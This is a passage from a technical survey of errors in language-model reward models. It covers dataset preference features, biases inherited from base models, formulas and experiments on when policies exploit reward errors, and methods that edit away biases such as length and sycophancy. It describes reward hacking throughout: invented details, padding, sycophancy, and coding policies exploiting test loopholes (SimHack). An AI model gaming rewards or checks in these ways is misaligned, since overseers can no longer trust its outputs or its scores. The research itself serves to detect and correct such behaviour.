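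Their method starts with a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents a response's meaning. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of that feature and negative when response B does.

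GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these decisions correlate significantly with its values. Finally they estimate how each feature predicts the annotators' choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + g\,\ell).$$

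Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $a$, $b_j$ and $g$ are fitted numbers. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing mathematics problems and other questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. The third column is the change, in percentage points, in a response's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival.

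| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public chatbot website) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16 |
| HH-RLHF (dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9 |
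| PRISM (conversations about values) | Declines to give an opinion on a controversy | −14 | 20 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13 |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10 |

The datasets contradict each other. LMArena's voters tend to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer responses that refuse to help with a crime. Jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets. The preferences may then cancel out, or the reward model may learn to apply each preference to prompts that resemble the dataset it came from, which would produce the kind of bias that appears on some topics and reverses on others.

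The features also show which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. A developer can check how the responses differ before paying for labels.

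Fein and colleagues suggest that a reward model may favour text that sounds like a particular language model because that language model wrote some of the responses in the reward model's preference data.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predict choices, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF descriptions therefore leave out most of what a reward model could learn from that dataset.

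Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This is weaker support than it seems because the judge was told to ignore direction, so the test checks only whether the method finds the subject an annotator cared about. An annotator who liked a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

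Three outside researchers also rated 47 predictive features. By their median ratings, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, but the raters did not judge whether the feature descriptions were accurate. Of Movva and colleagues' top 50 features, 43 significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of 50 for *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that prompts a language model to propose principles behind the choices.

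Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features are correlational, so a feature can predict which responses annotators reject without identifying the reason. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that bring up sustainability tend to lose, probably because annotators disliked the irrelevance. In the sample pairs, a user asks for help with an outfit or a website, and the losing response turns to renting clothes or hosting on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

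A reward model could still learn to penalise every mention of sustainability, because that rule fits nearly all the preference pairs. It would then give low scores to good answers about reducing emissions. Testing it on counterfactual pairs for prompts about the environment would show whether it had learned this rule.

The evidence that a reward model learned its error from the preference data is stronger for refusals on LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found cases where voters preferred toxic or sexual content to correct refusals. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and retrained a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere. Because only the labels changed, much of the error can be traced to those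 votes.

Influence functions are meant to trace an error to individual preference pairs without retraining the reward model, by estimating how its behaviour would change if one pair counted for slightly more or less. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that they can detect complex labeller biases in preference datasets. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually reweighting or removing examples. Influence functions are therefore better used to choose which labels to change in a retraining experiment than as a substitute for the experiment.

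### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models trained on the same pairs can still disagree, as the Gemma and Llama models did over "Love" and "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They had ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing ever, in various wordings, and half for the worst.

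The words came from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One of them, the Big Two, covers agency (pursuing individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (forming and keeping relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). For each reward model and prompt, the researchers compared the median ranks of the two groups of words.

On prompts requesting the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts requesting the worst thing, whereas a general bias toward certain words would have raised them on both kinds of prompt. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43).

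Both the Gemma and Llama models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both "best" and "worst" prompts. This pattern looks more like familiarity with the words than a moral preference.

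To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns. They found the same contrast between agency and communion in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only on text, so the contrast predates any preference training.

They also scored individual tokens by the implicit reward between the two models, weighted by probability. If $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama, its score is

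$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

A token with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$ scores $-0.35$. A junk token with $p = 10^{-12}$ and $q = 10^{-9}$ scores almost zero, even though its log ratio is much larger, at 6.9. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those words got the ten highest scores.

With Gemma 2 2B as the starting model and Llama 3.2 3B as the result, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

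### How much preference data shrinks the difference

The ten released reward models differ in more than their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during roughly the first third of training. It then stopped narrowing, and a gap remained at the end of training.

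They repeated the training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. More data reduced the gap, and the source of the data made little difference. About 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to overcome most of the gap. This figure is rough, since it comes from two small base models and one contrast in values. It also didn't hold for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between the Qwen and Llama reward models remained at 106,000 pairs, and on the Skywork data it seemed, if anything, to widen during training.

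Other researchers' reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. These results therefore don't show that ordinary training needs that much data to close the gap.

These experiments show that the base model affects the scores, but not that either reward model is wrong, since people can reasonably rank love above freedom or the reverse. The problem for the developer is that nobody chose the ranking. It probably survives training partly because few preference pairs contrast agency with communion, so the labels do little to change it. Running Movva and colleagues' method on the Skywork data would show whether any feature captures the contrast.

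Reward models with different origins can also lean toward the same groups' opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted seven reward models' scores for survey answers into probabilities and compared them with the answers of American demographic groups. The match varied more between models than between groups, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models (average rank correlation 0.67). Shared data or similar web text could explain this consistency, but so could the measure, because a model with nearly equal scores for every answer would best match whichever groups' answers are most evenly split. The overall match also depends on the scale of each model's scores.

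### Matching the repair to the source

If the labels express the unwanted preference, as with refusals on LMArena, developers have to change the labels, remove the affected pairs, or give annotators different instructions. A better learning algorithm would not fix the error, because it would learn the same preference more accurately.

Relabelling would do harm in the sustainability case, because the annotators were probably right about each pair. The data needs more pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the better answer discusses it. If the reward model inherited a value from its base model, a developer can add pairs that contrast the values directly or start from another base model, which will have its own leanings. If annotators relied on facts missing from the reward model's input, those facts need to be added to the input.

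The source of Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces is still unknown, but a researcher with the training pairs could look for it in the same way, by counting how often the responses differ in spacing and which one was preferred. If hardly any differ, the model cannot have learned the preference directly from the labels. Testing Skywork-Qwen-8B, which has a different base model but was trained by the same method, would then help to show whether the preference came from the Llama base model.

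## Predicting whether a trained policy will exploit the error

An error in a reward model matters in training only if the policy learns to write the responses that the error favours. Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces or invented details, but a policy trained on its scores could pick up one habit and not the other. The constructions in *Reward Bias Substitution* show that the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the reward model.

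By the formula for the trained policy, the best policy under a penalty for drift multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. Suppose that an attribute adds a constant bonus $b$ to the score and has no connection with anything else that affects the score. Let $p$ be the share of responses with the attribute before training and $p'$ the share afterwards. Everything except the bonus then cancels:

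$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{b/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a fixed factor. The final odds depend as much on the starting odds as on the factor, so a behaviour that the starting model never shows will not appear after training.

### Two worked cases

Wang and colleagues measured an average bonus of 0.41 for triple spacing on one batch of prompts about politics, and 2.52 for invented details on prompts about made-up events. The table uses these averages as constant bonuses and sets $\beta$ to 0.5. The starting rates are made up for illustration, with plausible rates in the first two rows and the same rates swapped in the last two.

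| Behaviour | Bonus | Odds multiplied by | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spacing | 0.41 | 2.27 | 1 in a million | 2.3 in a million |
| Invented details | 2.52 | 154 | 10% | 94% |
| Triple spacing | 0.41 | 2.27 | 10% | 20% |
| Invented details | 2.52 | 154 | 1 in a million | 154 in a million |

If invented details started in one in a million responses, they would still be very rare after training, while triple spacing that started in 10% of responses would reach one in five. A developer who ranked errors by bonus alone would put invented details first regardless of how often each error occurred before training.

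Weakening the penalty changes this. The attribute appears in more than half of responses once $\beta$ falls below

$$\beta^* = \frac{b}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

For invented details, which start at 10% of responses, $\beta^*$ is 1.15, so even a strong penalty would not suppress them. For triple spacing, which starts at one in a million, $\beta^*$ is 0.03. As $\beta$ falls towards $\beta^*$, there is little warning that a rare behaviour is about to become common. A behaviour that starts at one in a million appears in 2% of responses when $b/\beta$ is 10, 55% when it is 14, and 98% when it is 18.

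Repeated training has a similar effect if each round measures drift from the latest policy rather than the original model. Each round at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of triple spacing by 2.27, and after 17 rounds more than half of all responses would have it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the policy writes. If InstructGPT's policy had answered each of its 31,000 training prompts once and used triple spaces in one answer in a million, the chance of even one such answer would have been 3%. But a policy can reach a rare behaviour in steps. Wang and colleagues found that extra spacing in general also raised the score, so a policy that learned to double its spaces might begin to triple some of them.

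The bonus for invented details also varies, and the effect depends on whether it varies between prompts or between responses to the same prompt. If the bonus is 1.52 on half of the prompts and 3.52 on the other half, its average is still 2.52, but the final rates are 70% and 99%, which average 85% instead of 94%. If it varies in the same way between responses to a single prompt, the final rate is 98%, because training favours the responses with the larger bonus.

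A more serious problem is that counterfactual pairs isolate the attribute, whereas the starting model's own responses do not. For those, the correct factor is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=1\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=0\right]},$$

where the averages run over the starting model's responses with and without the attribute. If responses with triple spaces also tend to contain typos that lower the score by 1, the odds of triple spacing fall by two thirds during training, despite the bonus.

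The effect of a $\beta$ of 0.5 depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer divided Skywork-V2-8B's scores by 5 before training, invented details would rise from 10% to only 23%.

### Why a good audit does not guarantee a good policy

An audit tests a reward model on responses that people or existing models have already written. Training then moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so overestimates are more common among the trained policy's responses than in the audit.

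Gans describes this by writing the reward as a mixture of the true quality of a response, $q$, and a spurious feature, $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the starting model gives three kinds of answer. Correct answers make up 60% and score 0.3. Plain wrong answers make up 39% and score 0. The remaining 1% are wrong answers with an invented quotation, which have $s = 1$ and score 0.7. If an audit draws pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from this model, the reward model ranks 97.5% of the pairs correctly. The next table shows the best policy for several penalties. Drift is the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ from the starting model, in nats.

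| Penalty $\beta$ | Drift (nats) | Average reward | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.19 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 4.43 | 0.69 | 2 |

The reward rises throughout, but the policy's accuracy rises and then collapses. With a mild penalty for drift, the policy mostly replaces plain wrong answers with correct ones. With a very weak penalty, 98% of its answers contain an invented quotation. The reward model is the same in every row, so a developer cannot use its 97.5% accuracy to predict which of these policies training will produce.

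A low average error does not rule out exploitation either. Suppose that a reward model is exact except that it overrates one kind of response by 10 points, and that this kind makes up one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs. The average error is 0.001, and a test on 1,000 random responses would include none of this kind about 90% of the time. Yet at $\beta = 0.5$ the extra 10 points multiply the odds of such a response by about 485 million, so the trained policy would produce almost nothing else. For such responses to stay below 1% after training, they would have to be so rare at the start that the average error was about 0.0000000002. An average error that small would prevent the exploitation, but no realistic test set could establish it.

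A limit on the largest error would be much more useful than average accuracy. If the proxy reward is within $\delta$ of the true reward for every response, the proxy's score can be at most $\delta$ too high for the policy that training chooses and at most $\delta$ too low for the best policy, so the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most $2\delta$ on the true objective, including the penalty. But nobody can check every possible response, which is one reason to search for extreme errors as well as measuring average accuracy.

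### How far a policy can go before the true reward falls

Measuring this rise and fall with human judges would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating one reward model as the truth. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each small model and checked the results with the large one, which they called the gold model.

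They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the starting model writes $n$ responses and the small reward model selects one. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning, without a penalty for drift in most experiments. If $d$ is the square root of the drift in nats, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c \ln d).$$

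The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2c)$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a drift of 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats.

The formula for best-of-$n$ is convincing because Gao and colleagues chose it from data with $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less convincing near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

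If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of every point gained would be real, and the gold score would never drop. Because it did drop, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, length may be a sign of quality only up to a point, and they had seen policies write very long answers in other similar experiments.

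Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, were harder to exploit. A penalty for drift made the policy stop drifting sooner but did not raise the gold score at a given drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They calculated that splitting a run into $k$ stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons for each, would add $c\,d\ln k$ to the gold score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage.

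Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from $M$ comparisons and a drift of $K$ nats is at most

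$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2\rho M)\}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the best that a policy can do is pick the best relevant one among them. More drift than the data can support adds nothing to this bound, and in practice it gives the policy room to exploit errors. With ten times as much data, the theory supports only about 2.3 more nats of drift.

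In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which increases by only 11% as $M$ rises from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form.

These curves predict the overall loss from optimising too hard, but not which error causes it. They also don't show any error that the gold model shares with the reward models trained on its labels. If both gave higher scores to answers with invented quotations, the gold score would rise as the policy invented more of them.

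### When more capable policies do worse

Researchers can observe the loss of true reward directly in simulated tasks where they write the true reward. Pan and colleagues trained policies on nine faulty rewards in four environments: traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the policy's network by two to four orders of magnitude, and in some tasks also the length of training, the precision of the policy's actions or the quality of its observations. More capable policies often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true reward.

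In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped sharply at some network size as the policy changed strategy. With a reward for average speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway while slightly slowing the traffic, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. A developer who tested only small networks would have seen no sign of this change. In the fifth case, the true reward declined without a sharp drop. Larger networks reduced a diabetic patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost the patient more than the emergency visits it prevented.

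Pan and colleagues also checked whether a simple audit would have given a warning. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy from early in training and 30 runs of the trained policy. The correlation was usually lower for the trained policy but still clearly positive in most tasks, including some where the policy exploited the error. Only one of the traffic rewards had a negative correlation.

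Gao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount. But they compared only two sizes, and both policies started as language models that could already write fluent text of many kinds. Pan and colleagues' policies had to learn their task from scratch, so a small network may have been unable to carry out the exploit. For a language model, size probably matters most for exploits that require skill, such as writing a convincing false proof, and much less for padding.

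### Forecasts before training

With little compute, a researcher can use the formula for the best policy to estimate how common an attribute will be after training. The researcher samples many responses from the starting model, scores them, and weights each in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The estimate is the weighted share of responses with the attribute, and it doesn't require assuming a constant bonus. Aouad and colleagues used this weighting as one of two optimisation methods, but they compared average rewards, not particular behaviours, and trained no policy to check the results.

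The method works only for behaviours that appear in the sample. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts, or about a million responses. If 10% of them contained invented details, there would be about 100,000 examples to learn from, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would appear about once.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use data from other training runs to predict the training step at which at least half of a policy's attempts will be exploits. They study coding tasks in which automated checks supply the reward and the policy can exploit one of two known loopholes. For each task, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve it correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. At each step, the simulator samples outcomes from these probabilities and updates the probabilities using a rule learned from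 real runs.

The simulator was fitted on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then tested on eight new training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median step were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the set-ups correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking. Five real runs of each set-up predicted further runs less well, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the timing varies so much between runs. The comparison is impressive, although eight set-ups are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

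Deng and colleagues also found that exploitation did not always take over sooner when its initial rate was higher. This is consistent with the formula for the best policy, which describes only the end of training. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all changed the timing. Using the simulator, they found task orders that let training run 96.6% longer before exploitation took over.

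SimHack requires a loophole that researchers already know and can detect, as well as real training runs in which the policy exploits it. It doesn't examine a reward model. It can help a developer choose a safer training set-up, but it could not have revealed the problem with triple spaces in advance.

The distortion index in Nadaf's library is meant to predict exploitation from the reward model and its tests alone. A researcher lists the qualities that matter and the tests that measure them, and the index is high for any quality that the tests cover poorly. The theory is that optimizing a policy against the reward model will degrade those qualities. Nadaf proposes to check this by leaving one quality out of the tests, predicting that it will get worse, and training a policy to see whether it does. He has not run the experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the index predicts anything.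 The index also leaves out how often the starting model shows each behaviour, which made the difference between 154 in a million and 94% in the worked cases.

No published study appears to have used a reward model alone to predict which errors a policy will exploit, and then trained the policy to check. Planted errors would make this practical. Researchers could add bonuses of different sizes to behaviours with different starting rates, record how often they expect each behaviour to occur after training, and then train the policy. A large bonus for a very rare behaviour would be the most informative case, because a ranking by bonus size predicts that the behaviour will spread, while the formula predicts that it won't.

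## Removing an error and checking that it is gone

A developer who expects a policy to exploit an error in a reward model will want to remove it. Trying to remove it also tests the diagnosis. If an instrument has located the cause of Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces, changing that part of the network should end the preference and leave other scores nearly unchanged. If the preference remains or unrelated scores change substantially, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

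Retraining on corrected labels reduced the error about refusals on LMArena, but it can change all the weights, so it shows little about where the network computes an error. More targeted methods edit a small, specified part of a trained reward model.

### Cancelling a direction

Fein and colleagues removed biases by cancelling one direction in the reward model's final state. For the hedging penalty, they built a concept direction $p$, as Nadaf did, from pairs of answers with and without their hedging phrase. When the edited model scores a new response with final state $h$, it uses

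$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

where $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the state extends along $p$. At $\alpha = 1$ the edit removes that part of the state completely.

In the earlier two-number example, the reward direction is $(2, -1)$, the state is $(0.9, -0.2)$ and the reward is 2.0. If $p$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the state extends 0.38 along it. Removing that part leaves $(0.672, -0.504)$, and the reward falls to 1.85. Changing the reward direction to $(1.76, -1.32)$ and leaving the state alone gives the same result. In general, when the last layer is linear,

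$$w_r^{\top}h' = \left(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r^{\top}p)\,p\right)^{\top}h,$$

so the method amounts to a single edit of the last layer's weights.

Part of the edit's success is automatic. In the pairs used to compute $p$, the average hedged state and the average plain state differ only along $p$, so their average scores become equal at $\alpha = 1$ even if $p$ also contains something other than hedging. Evidence that $p$ captures the intended attribute has to come from other responses or from the edit's effect on individual pairs.

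This evidence is fairly good for hedging. After the edit, every reward model preferred plain answers on the questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it ranked wrongly. The penalty had apparently masked some information in the scores about the model's own reliability. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in RewardBench 2 responses on which the original and edited models disagreed. The responses that the edited model preferred expressed significantly more uncertainty.

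Fein and colleagues also corrected for length, using a direction built from verbose and concise correct answers to school mathematics problems. On RewardBench 2, the edit reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, which favours long answers. For Skywork-V2-8B, which penalises verbose correct answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Both changes countered the model's original bias. For answer order, the edit significantly reduced the variation between positions in three of the five models.

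The researchers also tested the length edit in best-of-$n$ sampling, with 64 candidate answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers built a new length direction for AlpacaEval from 293 of its prompts, so the result doesn't show that one direction works everywhere.

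The edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one percentage point. It was 70.1% before any edit, still 70.1% after the hedging edit, and 69.3% after the length edit, the position edit or all three together. Fein and colleagues set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss, which is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

Fein and colleagues could not reduce sycophancy without a side effect. Reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or caused some other loss. This would be expected if agreement shifts the reward model's internal state in the same way whether or not the user is right, because subtracting one fixed direction could not treat the two cases differently. Fein and colleagues argue that the preference for particular models' styles would be similarly hard to remove, because style is mixed up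 with content and can affect the score in different ways on different prompts.

Removing bias related to stated confidence had mixed results. Fein and colleagues repeated their test of confidence labels after cancelling the directions associated with the labels. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the label the model preferred and its accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-8B, the same edit reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while an edit at half strength left it at 0.35. In that model, the directions evidently contained useful information as well as bias, so removing them completely did harm.

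### Choosing edits for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, also edit only the last layer, but they find the directions differently and choose which attributes to correct for each new dataset. They start with a list of attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. They then train a sparse autoencoder on differences between the final states of preferred and rejected responses, reserving one feature for each attribute. The length feature, for example, learns to track length from natural differences between responses, and rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response determine its sign. Another part of the training accounts for changes that all the rewrites share, such as the polish that RATE was designed to cancel.

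If $z_a$ is the strength of the feature for attribute $a$, the method calculates the covariance $C_a$ between the final state and $z_a$, and edits the weights along it:

$$w_a = w_r - \lambda\,\frac{w_r^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a.$$

This is Fein and colleagues' edit with $C_a$ as the direction, except for the tiny constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues choose the strength $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit.

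For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the top-ranked edit or a combination of several. This requires no data on which responses people preferred. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across five reward models. Retraining here means further training with the stronger of the two existing bias-reduction methods that Liu and colleagues tried.

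| Benchmark | Original | Retraining | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard level | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The gains are substantial for an edit to a single layer, but they don't show that the named attributes caused the errors. When Liu and colleagues edited along the autoencoder's own direction for each attribute, the three benchmarks improved by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. The covariance direction includes everything that tends to accompany the attribute in the preference data. For length, that could mean headings, extra examples or a more thorough answer. The selection rule has a similar weakness, because a reward that varies strongly with length may be correct for that dataset.

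Liu and colleagues also trained two policies on the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
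| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is stronger evidence than the benchmarks, because it measures how policies behaved under the edited reward. The edit reduced verbosity and sycophancy without lowering judged quality. But the test covers only one reward model, and on two of the three benchmarks that model had gained more from editing than any other.

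### Holding neurons at a fixed value

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons throughout the reward model. They consider five features that a program can count: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. They use 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity at the last token correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature. When the reward model scores a response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples.

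If $m$ stands for the selected neurons' activity and $m^*$ for the medians, the method compares two responses by

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*).$$

In causal inference, this is a controlled direct effect, the difference that remains when an intermediate cause has the same value in both cases. This interpretation holds only if the feature's unwanted influence runs through the chosen neurons and those neurons carry little other information. Shinoda and colleagues choose the neurons by correlation, so they could mistake a neuron that responds to thoroughness for one that responds to length. They acknowledge that their causal graph is simple and may fit poorly when a bias is spread widely through the network.

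The edits and most of their effects were small. The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.1% on RewardBench and from 45.7% to 47.6% on the hard level of RM-Bench. The method changed 0.085% of the neurons in FsfairX, and accuracy on the hard level fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to label preference data and trained language models on the labels with direct preference optimisation. The edits raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM's labels and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX's. But the edits had not made FsfairX's labels less biased. The preferred response was the longer one in 63.2% of pairs before the edits and 63.4% afterwards, and the share with more bold text rose by about a point. The improvement with FsfairX's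 labels therefore apparently did not come from removing a preference for length or bold text.

Their tests of an older method show that a gain on hard examples can mislead. Huang and colleagues' calibration method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate from the reward. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard level, where the better response has the plainer style, from 49.8% to 80.1%. On the easy level, where the better response has the richer style, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. The hard-level results for *BIASREDUCER* cannot rule out a milder version of this reversal, although its limit on lost accuracy gives some protection.

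### How a correction can pass its own test

*Reward Bias Substitution*, whose lead authors also led the work on cancelling directions, argues that results like these cannot establish that a correction worked. The argument begins by describing the proxy reward $\tilde R$ as a weighted sum of named features, such as length and confidence, plus a remainder:

$$\tilde R = \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i + \tilde R_{\perp}.$$

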